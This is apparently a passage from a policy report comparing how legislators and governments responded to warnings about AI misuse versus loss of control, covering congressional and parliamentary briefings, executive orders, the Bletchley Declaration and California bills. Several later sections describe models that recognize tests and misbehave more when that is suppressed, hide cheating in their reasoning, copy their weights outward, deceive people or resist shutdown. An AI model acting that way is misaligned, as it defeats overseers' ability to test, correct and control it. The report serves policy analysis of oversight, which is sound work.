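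Akash Wasil, who worked on policy with the Center for AI Safety in 2023, thought indirectness was also bad for the advocates. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue with hath, he wrote as Orpheus that people working on AI risk discouraged one another from saying plainly what they believed and preferred messages their audience would receive well. He accepted that some people in Washington would lose influence by being fully direct, but he was surprised by how strong the pressure to be indirect was, and he thought it had slowed new policy work. He also worried about advocates who build up influence and never use it.

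In a later review of the dialogue, Wasil gave a reason that has more to do with policy than with trust. As he understands it, Washington's standard response to a dangerous new technology is to try to develop it first, because it sees the main threat as an adversary getting there sooner. Officials who have learned only that AI is powerful and dangerous are likely to respond the same way. Wasil thinks that would be a mistake, mainly because of misalignment, since a country gains little from building AI first if it cannot control it.

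These objections don't fully apply to Amodei, who told senators why he was starting with nearer risks. An advocate who talks about bioweapons but hides a greater fear has much more to lose if an official finds out. But Amodei's openness doesn't answer Wasil's point about policy, because a senator might still remember the bioweapons and forget the rest.

### Wasil's meetings in Congress

Wasil went to Washington in May and June 2023, while helping the Center for AI Safety answer a government request for comments on AI accountability. He had first asked 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance for advice. Most thought talking to policymakers was important, but few had done it, and one prominent person told him not to go. He sent a short email to staffers who handled technology policy and was impressed by how many replied. He held about 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with legislative assistants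 and correspondents, who rank below a member's chief of staff and legislative director.

He told staffers that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI. After the one-sentence statement on extinction, which he had helped draft, was published, he mentioned that too. Then he paused for questions. Staffers often asked about extinction, and they also asked about deepfakes and how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

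Wasil found that most of them had no firm opinion and were eager to learn, though he had expected some to dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction. Many could see how AI might threaten global security, and some said they were worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

Wasil's account is good evidence that congressional staff would listen politely, and sometimes with interest, to talk of extinction only weeks after people in the White House briefing room had chuckled at Yudkowsky's warning. But although Wasil mentioned loss of control openly, he included it in a longer list of threats and rarely made it his main point. He wrote that he would probably emphasize it more if he did the work again. His account therefore cannot show whether staffers would have accepted or rejected a detailed warning about loss of control.

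Wasil's account suggests that disbelief was not the main obstacle. Staffers often seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that somebody else did. Only about 10 percent of offices had a member interested enough to consider introducing legislation or taking a large part in someone else's. Wasil counted about four staffers who cared a great deal and were well placed to help advance a bill. Many people asked him for draft legislation, and he wished he had brought some.

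A warning about bioweapons would have run into most of the same difficulties. Misuse may be easier to believe in, but that matters less if staffers already half believe in the danger and lack the time, a bill or an interested boss. Most of the senators on the panel that July asked about neither weapons nor loss of control after hearing detailed warnings about both, which fits this reading.

Wasil discounted staffers' friendliness, since they are supposed to be kind to visitors, and gave more weight to what they did afterward. A few introduced him to colleagues or sent him work their offices were drafting, and he met two members of Congress this way. The people he met were also the ones who had answered an email about AI, at a time when he thought staffers were unusually curious about the subject.

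By the time of his later review, he thought telling officials that AI mattered for national security was no longer so useful, because they had accepted it. He advised advocates to explain specific threats, especially misalignment, and to bring draft text. This is one insider's impression, but it supports part of the claim that the security framing won official attention. He still wanted advocates to keep the framing, and told them to remember that American officials judge any proposal, including an international agreement, by American interests.

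### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI focused its meetings on extinction and loss of control. García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, a similar share were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimated that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks.

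She asked each to support a short statement noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. It praises specialized AI, such as systems for science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Early on, staffers and members who saw the wording predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but by May 2025 about one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed.

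Her method was direct, but she opened with the extinction statement, letting the parliamentarian read the names of its signatories, rather than with machines escaping control. She found that such scenarios seemed abrupt without preparation, and that a campaigner who simply asserted a risk of extinction would have to prove it alone. She then explained that developers train an AI system on large amounts of data rather than program it line by line, and do not fully understand the result. If someone suspected the company heads of exaggerating to attract investors, she pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the risks.

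Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people using them, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He took both dangers seriously in a speech to security officials.

By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. By May 5, 125 had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum that lgonza co-wrote. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters had signed after meeting its staff.

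These figures refute the strongest form of the claim about misuse, that officials will not respond to warnings about uncontrollable AI. More than a hundred legislators from several parties signed a statement that begins with extinction and never mentions terrorists or pathogens. Some then acted in Parliament. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. According to lgonza, the House of Commons had not considered it as of May.

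The figures are much weaker evidence about which message works better. ControlAI's success rate rose from a third to about a half while the statement stayed the same. García Martínez attributes the change to the number of colleagues who had already signed. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to others, and parliamentarians found it easier to join people they trusted. A statement about AI and bioweapons might have spread the same way once it had 50 names.

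Many of the signatories signed for reasons other than a briefing. Even if ControlAI had converted 48.5 percent of 160 people, that would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. Others signed by email or before a meeting began, and lgonza attributes roughly five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

The success rate is also limited to people who agreed to a briefing. ControlAI says it started with cold outreach to all British lawmakers, and anyone who thought the subject absurd could have ignored the email. Its 125 supporters are about 9 percent of those lawmakers. The results are ControlAI's own. Like Wasil, García Martínez knows that politicians are polite, so she counts signatures rather than compliments. But signing carries little political risk compared with voting against the party leadership.

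The assessment by lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentary supporters a year. ControlAI, with about three people working on Parliament, gained about 94 a year on lgonza's count of 16 months, or 75 if the campaign began with García Martínez's first meetings in September 2024. This suggests that ControlAI recruited quickly for a small group with a novel cause. The authors disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. A more serious problem is that none of the eight campaigns was about AI, so the comparison cannot show whether three people warning about bioweapons would have recruited faster.

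Most of the people ControlAI met had no power over government policy. For the period from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and others who favored the technology, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers and security officials may respond differently from backbench MPs and peers, who can sign a statement without having to carry it out.

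The signatories may also have been responding partly to ControlAI's national-security framing. ControlAI avoided talk of misuse, but the statement they signed calls superintelligence a security threat, and ControlAI describes them as a coalition that recognizes it as one. Sobel's amendment defines an emergency partly by serious damage to national security. Bourgon had similarly combined loss of control with security remedies at Schumer's forum.

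ControlAI's American campaign is smaller. In roughly nine months, about 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staffers in more than 90 congressional offices. The published totals do not include how many of them took a public position, so there is no American figure to compare with the British one. Members of PauseAI, a protest group, also met congressional staff in 2026 to ask for a treaty with China to halt frontier AI and for public statements on extinction risk. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by a participant, describes the meetings as hard to evaluate but apparently positive, with useful questions and some signs of interest. Wasil's meetings three years earlier had ended similarly.

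### What an experiment would have to compare

To test whether officials respond better to misuse than to loss of control, a researcher would need to randomly send similar officials a message about one or the other, with the same sender and the same request. Neither Wasil's meetings nor ControlAI's briefings were designed to test this. Wasil usually discussed the dangers together, and ControlAI told everyone much the same thing.

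A field experiment by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff shows that such a study is feasible. They sent American state legislators messages about AI policy, and the legislators engaged with messages that told a story about as much as with those that gave expert information. This gives some reason to doubt that Casagrande's box of test tubes succeeded only because officials cannot follow technical evidence. But the researchers did not compare a story about a terrorist with one about a runaway AI system, so the experiment does not show which danger moves legislators more. Findings about state legislators also may not apply to officials on the National Security Council.

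Campaigners could run the missing comparison. By January 2026, constituents had used ControlAI's online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. A campaign with similar tools could randomly assign each constituent a letter about weapons or one about loss of control, then record which lawmakers replied, asked for a meeting or signed. It would need to send both letters from the start, because García Martínez's experience suggests that later signatories are partly responding to earlier ones.

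## Which concern did governments write into declarations, orders and laws?

Writing a danger into an order or a law is harder than signing a statement about extinction, because someone has to define the danger and decide which agency or company must act on it. Governments and legislators produced about a dozen important texts on frontier AI between July 2023 and September 2026. Most of them cover loss of control in some form, but only a few required anyone to act on it.

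### Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration

In July 2023, the month Amodei testified, the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from AI companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the risks the companies agreed to look for when red-teaming new models. Biological, chemical and radiological weapons come first, then hacking. Next come a system's ability to control physical equipment and "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves", which is a loss-of-control risk. Bias and discrimination come last. The promises applied only to models more powerful than any yet released.

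President Joe Biden turned some of these promises into duties on October 30, 2023, when he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It introduced a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", for large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such risks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Any one of these was enough for a model to qualify, even if its developer had added safeguards. Experts at CNAS (2023) described all three as potential national security risks, so in this definition, at least, the national-security framing included loss of control.

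Developers of these models had to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their red-teaming. Until the government published its own guidance on testing, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on four subjects:

- help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons
- finding and exploiting flaws in software
- operating other software in ways that affect what happens online or in the physical world
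- "the possibility for self-replication or propagation"

A company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report on that subject.

Misuse takes up much more of the order's section on safety and security. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons and to recommend rules for the models involved. He told the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, and the White House science office to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. He told the Energy Department to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Cloud-computing companies were to report foreigners who used their machines to train large models.

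No agency received a comparable assignment on models that evade human control. The closest was an instruction to the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write general guidance on red-teaming, which could have covered such evasion. Loss of control helped define which models fell under the order, but most of the work it assigned to officials concerned misuse.

Under an interim rule, developers had to report any model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

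The summit at Bletchley Park opened two days after Biden signed the order. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They wrote that substantial risks might come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which gives the two dangers equal weight. They added that they were especially concerned about such risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, two fields in which security agencies already worked. The declaration doesn't mention foreign adversaries, and it could hardly have done so with both China and the United States signing.

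Some people worried about extinction were fairly pleased with the Bletchley Declaration. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a forum post published as the text came out, graded the declaration's wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover. The declaration committed its signatories to more research and cooperation, but not to any particular test or rule.

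The follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced more specific language. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. Examples included a model that could help malicious people acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying itself and adapting without their involvement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join this agreement.

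### The senators' framework

In April 2024 four American senators proposed a plan that was much stricter than Biden's order but left out loss of control. They were Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans; Jack Reed of Rhode Island, a Democrat; and Angus King of Maine, an independent. They set out the plan in a letter to Schumer and the other leaders of the Senate's AI working group (Office of Senator Reed, 2024).

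Under their framework, a federal body would oversee models above the order's threshold of 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to notify it before training a model, build in safeguards against "four extreme risks" (the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons), and obtain a license before release. The overseers "would only consider" those safeguards when deciding on a license.

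The senators' framework would have given officials much more power than Biden's order did, but over a smaller set of dangers. If a company's tests showed that its new model refused every request about weapons and hacking but tried to copy itself to an outside server whenever staff prepared to shut it down, Biden's order would have required the company to report that result to the Commerce Department. The reporting rule did not let officials stop the release. Under the senators' framework, officials could have refused a license to a model that explained how to make nerve agents, but they would have had to license the self-copying model unless they decided that self-copying counted as a cyber threat.

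They knew the order well; their letter covers its computing threshold, its reports on large computing clusters and its rules for foreign cloud customers. But the letter describes the order as focused on CBRN and cyber risks, and omits the clause on evading human control and the reports on self-replication.

The rest of the senators' evidence is similarly selective. The only passage they quoted from the British government's October 2023 paper on frontier AI, which also covered loss of control, was about what bad actors might do. Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios received statements about loss of control from Bengio, Russell and Bourgon, but the senators cited only Casagrande's statement, which kept to biology. They also cited the MIT classroom exercise and a 2023 RAND report, but not RAND's January 2024 comparison, which found no advantage for teams with a chatbot, or OpenAI's trial from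 the same month. They conceded that a dedicated person could find much of the information online.

The senators did not publicly explain why they omitted loss of control. They may have thought it unlikely, or judged that a narrower bill had a better chance of passing. The Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* quotes Romney on "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large", but he described the aim as stopping foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing AI. Moran wanted American innovators to keep an edge over adversaries. The letter describes the framework as an addition to proposals on other AI risks. The framework would have had the overseers study "new risks" and report on them to Congress, so loss of control might have been added later.

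When the senators invited comments, Yudkowsky's institute (MIRI 2024) called the framework an excellent first step and asked them to require tests for "model autonomy", meaning harm that a model causes by its own behavior even when its users are well-intentioned. It argued that these tests should begin during development. A terrorist can misuse a model only after getting access to it, but a model that misbehaves on its own could do damage while its makers are still training it or using it internally. A license issued just before release would come too late to prevent that damage.

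MIRI also pointed out that the framework would provide some protection against loss of control, though it didn't mention that risk. Developers would have to protect their models' weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) from theft. At least at first, the same defenses would make it harder for a model to send its own weights somewhere less secure. But MIRI expected more specialized defenses to take a long time to build, and wanted the industry to plan for them early.

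Testing was a harder problem. To test for misuse, experts identify the most dangerous things a person might do with a model, then check whether the person can do them. To test for autonomy, they would have to establish everything the model could do, and MIRI thought the science for this did not yet exist. MIRI presented this as a reason to start the research, but it is also a reason for legislators to leave autonomy out of a licensing rule, because an official who refuses a license has to be able to defend the test behind the decision.

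MIRI also questioned the computing threshold. It estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 calculations to train, an equally capable model would take about an eighth as many two years later and would not fall under the rule.

### The bill that followed

In December 2024 the four senators, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill did not include MIRI's main request. Its required red-teaming standards "shall only address" CBRN and cyber risks. The head of the new office would need experience in national security, and its staff would need expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

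The bill's definition of red-teaming closely follows the one in Biden's order. Both include a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", a phrase that would cover a model deceiving its operators, but the senators limited the search to behaviors "related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks".

The bill was also weaker on misuse than the April framework. The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes a 90-day review of a model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval. Supporters described the bill more broadly than its text justified. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, wrote for an advocacy group that it would protect against "the misuse and misalignment" of powerful models. A measure of official attention based on press releases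 would therefore have counted it as a bill about misalignment.

AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page on a science-policy bill tracker, lists only one action, the bill's introduction. The bill expired two weeks later, when that Congress ended, and Romney left the Senate. It was limited to misuse, named after American dominance and backed by sponsors from both parties, but it was introduced so late that it had almost no chance of passing.

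### California and the European Union

California's legislators found a way to cover autonomous AI systems without deciding whether a machine can have goals. An early version of SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, listed two familiar harms, mass casualties from CBRN weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, it also listed the same amount of damage by a model that "autonomously engages in conduct that would be criminal" if a human did it.

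A court applying this definition would ask what the system did, whether anyone was supervising it, and whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime. It would not need to consider whether the system was conscious or evil, though García Martínez had found that some listeners think a system must be one or the other to scheme against people.

According to Inside Global Tech's summary, the version the legislature passed kept all three harms and required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Even this bill tied control closely to weapons. The findings in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* refer to AI development that is "not properly subject to human controls" and then describe the danger as the spread of weapons of mass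 destruction.

A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, *California SB 53* (2025), which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user."

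Those words refer to loss of control more plainly than almost anything else in American law, but a model that escaped its developer's control would count only if the escape could foreseeably contribute to harm on the scale of the damage threshold. The law also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This writes into law the comparison that critics of the 2023 bioweapons warnings had asked for, between what a chatbot reveals and what a search engine does.

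The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also covers both misuse and loss of control. It addresses four systemic risks, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists as cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

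### Washington after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. His administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to speed up American AI but kept much of the security agenda. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists the plan's provisions on biology. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on assurances of compliance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI safety institute, would work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks.

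The plan also contains a short passage on research into AI control, interpretability and robustness. Another provision treats something close to misalignment as a foreign threat, directing officials to look for backdoors and "other malicious behavior" in AI systems made by adversaries. Hopkins describes how a state might build an agent that gives safe answers during testing but, once in use, makes a dangerous pathogen when a scientist has asked for something less harmful. As evidence that this is possible, she cites a study in which models gave deceptive answers to get through safety training. People who fear misalignment also see models that hide their behavior from testers as a central worry, but in Hopkins's scenario a foreign government plants the behavior deliberately.

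In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal, who had run the 2023 hearings together, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would make developers submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing program before release. It is meant to address incidents including loss of control and scheming by AI systems, as well as weaponization by foreign adversaries. Blumenthal had raised both kinds of danger together in July 2023, when he talked about runaway systems and engineered viruses.

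In spring 2026, Trump administration officials began to embrace government review of unreleased models after a new generation proved able to break into computer networks, according to a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried that August. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary national security oversight without requiring licenses or approval before release. The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

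Those reviews are narrow. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, describes a classified review in which developers may give agencies 30 days with a new model before release. The review covers cyber risks but leaves out other catastrophic risks, "including, conspicuously, bio". The order therefore omits loss of control and the biological danger that Casagrande had presented at the White House. The administration changed its position because by 2026 models were visibly capable of hacking.

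On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The title refers to the kind of AI that people worried about loss of control had warned of since 2023, but the measures concern who checks a company's work, so the accord doesn't fit a comparison of the dangers governments named.

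### Eleven texts compared

The table shows which dangers each of the other texts singles out. The entries for the California bills come from their definitions of severe harm, and those for the June 2026 order come from the scope of its model reviews. A dash means the text does not single out that danger.

| Date | Text | Binding? | CBRN | Cyber | Foreign adversaries | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
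| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | No | Yes | Yes | – | Self-replication |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Yes, until January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No | Biotechnology only | Yes | – | "unintended issues of control" |
| April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework | No, a proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
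| August 2024 | California SB 1047 | No, vetoed | Yes | Yes | – | Unsupervised criminal acts |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | No, expired | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | Yes | Yes | – | "loss of control" |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | On agencies only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Research on AI control |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
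| September 2025 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No, a bill | Weaponization in general | Threats to infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | On agencies only | – | Yes | – | – |

All 11 texts cover cyberattacks or attacks on infrastructure, and 10 cover weapons or the science behind them. Eight cover loss of control in some form, including all three from 2023, which counts against the claim that officials at the time would listen only to concerns about weapons. The three that leave it out are US federal texts from 2024 and 2026.

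Only U.S. federal texts name foreign adversaries. Three of the five that do, Biden's order, the Action Plan and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, also cover loss of control, so writing about rivals did not prevent officials from writing about control. A "yes" can stand for very different amounts of text. Biden's order gives weapons a subsection with deadlines for several departments, but it covers evading human control only in one clause of a definition and part of one reporting rule.

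### What lasted

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, and companies no longer had to report tests for biological weapons or self-replication. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order resemble tasks in Biden's, but the reporting requirement for developers did not return.

The biological provisions fared better on paper. Trump put some of the same measures in writing, though he and Biden agreed on little else about AI policy. In May 2025 he signed another order, on biological research, that renewed Biden's condition that institutions with federal research money buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. Hopkins also traces the Action Plan's provision on testing frontier models to a similar one in the White House's national security memorandum *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*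 (2024), which Biden had issued because his order called for it.

Trump directed officials to produce a revised framework for DNA screening by August 2025, but a year later it had not appeared. A White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening the Biden-era policy, which the official called inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people who had worked on it.

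Far fewer people were available to write the new one. Three former officials told the Post that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Biden's term. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on the subject. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor. The administration also removed all staff from the White House pandemic preparedness office, and reopened it only when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026.

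The former officials spoke anonymously, and people who have left a government often think poorly of their successors. But several of them gave the same account, some had worked for both Trump and Biden, and the White House official who replied did not address the questions about staffing. The cuts were part of broader reductions in public health and science, and they fell on biosecurity while senior officials, including Trump at the United Nations, were still talking about preventing biological weapons disasters. They therefore do not show that the administration had considered the warnings about AI and bioweapons and rejected them.

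The companies kept talking to the government. In July 2025 OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at its headquarters for a meeting on using AI in biological defense. In the summer of 2026 it held a series of briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies, a person familiar with them told the Post. By then the White House had fewer specialists of its own to judge what it heard about biological weapons than it had at the time of Casagrande's briefing three years earlier.

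Casagrande's test tubes had most clearly shown the need for suppliers to check their orders. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen both orders and customers. *Five Things* explains that they still needed to ask because the major American companies screen voluntarily but many other suppliers do not, so a buyer turned away by one company can try another.

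## Did the security framing push loss of control aside?

In July 2023 Amodei told senators that work on nearer dangers could be practice for more distant ones. On this practice view, a government that learned to test whether models help with weapons would hire the right scientists, gain access to the companies and get used to examining models before release. It could then use the same people and powers to deal with models that resist their makers. On the displacement view, staff and ministers' time are limited, so work on terrorists and hackers will use up what might have gone to loss of control, and officials will come to think that misuse is the only AI risk.

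The practice view depends on whether measures built for misuse would work on a misaligned model, while the displacement view depends on what happened inside governments that took up the security framing. The British and American AI safety institutes are the best cases for testing the second, because both governments took the word "safety" out of the institutes' names in the first half of 2025.

### Which misuse measures help against a misaligned model

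Tests of hacking ability designed with criminals in mind also show how capable a model would be of escaping, because a model that copies itself to an outside computer has to get past the defenses around it. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper on alignment for national-security agencies, says that a model's chance of escaping depends on its hacking ability, its access to the internet and the strength of the defenses.

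Misalignment is harder to test for than misuse. Testers can look for misuse by asking the model for help and seeing how much it gives them, but to look for misalignment they have to learn what it does when it thinks nobody is checking, and models increasingly recognize tests. On some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often. A good result on such a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than it looks.

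Misuse and loss of control also differ in how developers can fix the problems that tests find. If red-teamers discover that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, its developer can train it to refuse. But if a model writes in its step-by-step reasoning that it is going to cheat on a task, training it not to write such things may leave it cheating without saying so. CNAS warns that agencies that reject models for revealing bad intentions will encourage developers to hide the problem. An official with experience only in misuse testing could easily make that mistake.

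Protecting a model's weights from theft also helps in part against loss of control. MIRI pointed out in 2024 that the same defenses would at first make it harder for a model to send its own weights elsewhere. But unlike a thief, a model starts inside the company. Developers use models to write training code, generate data and help evaluate the next model, and Withers and his colleagues compare this to giving the model a trusted insider's access. Security agencies have long experience guarding against disloyal insiders by limiting access, keeping logs and having people check one another's work. Those practices may be more useful against a misaligned model than anything agencies know about keeping foreign spies out.

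Loss of control needs a different trigger for incident reporting than misuse does. A company usually learns of misuse because someone has been harmed or an account is behaving suspiciously. The first sign of a loss of control might be an odd result in an experiment that harmed nobody. According to the House of Lords Library, a July 2025 RAND report on preparing for loss-of-control incidents, commissioned by the British government, recommended that governments and developers first agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. The report also recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers in AI companies.

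In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a technology and national security think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scale that shows how much the trigger for reporting matters. At Level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research. At Level 2, isolated incidents occur in products that people are using, or several research findings point to the same problem. At Level 3, such incidents form a pattern. Level 4 is the first level defined by measurable harm, and at Level 5 the means of control have failed. If a law required companies to report only incidents that caused harm, officials might hear nothing until Level 4.

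Refusals and customer screening help least against loss of control. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests assumes that the user is hostile and the model will behave as trained, but with a misaligned model, the user may be harmless and the training may have failed. Customer screening keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, as OpenAI tried to do when it limited access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. But the company still runs the model on its own computers, where its staff use it for work. Limiting access helps a little, because it reduces the number of places where a misaligned model could cause trouble.

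Some safeguards do not depend on who the attacker is. A DNA supplier that checks every order for dangerous sequences will catch an order from an AI system as readily as one from a terrorist. Testers can also adapt a misuse exercise by changing the attacker. CNAS recommends that agencies run red-team exercises in which people play a misaligned model. They would get the access the model would have, such as the ability to read and send email, and try to cause harm without triggering the agency's safeguards.

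Preparing for misuse only partly prepares governments for loss of control. They gain skilled testers, secure computers and a channel to the companies, which they would also need for loss of control, but no way to tell whether a well-behaved model is actually aligned.

### Do concerns compete?

The displacement view assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. In 2023, critics such as Narayanan made a related claim, that talk of extinction diverted attention from harms AI was already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

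Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, they were much more concerned about the immediate harms. At least among the public, then, concern about one AI danger can grow without reducing concern about another.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are only indirect evidence about what happened in governments. They tested whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, not whether talk of misuse crowds out concern about loss of control. They also surveyed members of the public, who can easily worry about two risks at once, whereas a government office that assigns ten people to bioweapons cannot assign the same ten to misalignment. And a few headlines in a survey are a much weaker influence than years of briefings. The experiments make it less plausible that concern about one risk reduces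 people's concern about another, but they don't rule out that misuse took government staff and money that would otherwise have gone to loss of control.

### Britain's institute

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described the institute's focus as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The release did not mention loss of control, and Kyle described the aim as protecting citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions".

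The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that had praised the July 2023 Senate hearing, objected the same day. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it pointed out that every harm on the list had a clear perpetrator. People usually speak of safety when a thing might be faulty, as with aircraft, and of security when they fear an attack. Looking only at misuse, it argued, was like worrying about who was flying an airplane and ignoring the airplane's condition. Faulty AI systems in power grids or financial markets could do enormous damage without any attacker, and models had already deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests. The group did not mind if American officials copied the name, as long as the American institute kept working on both misuse and faults in the systems.

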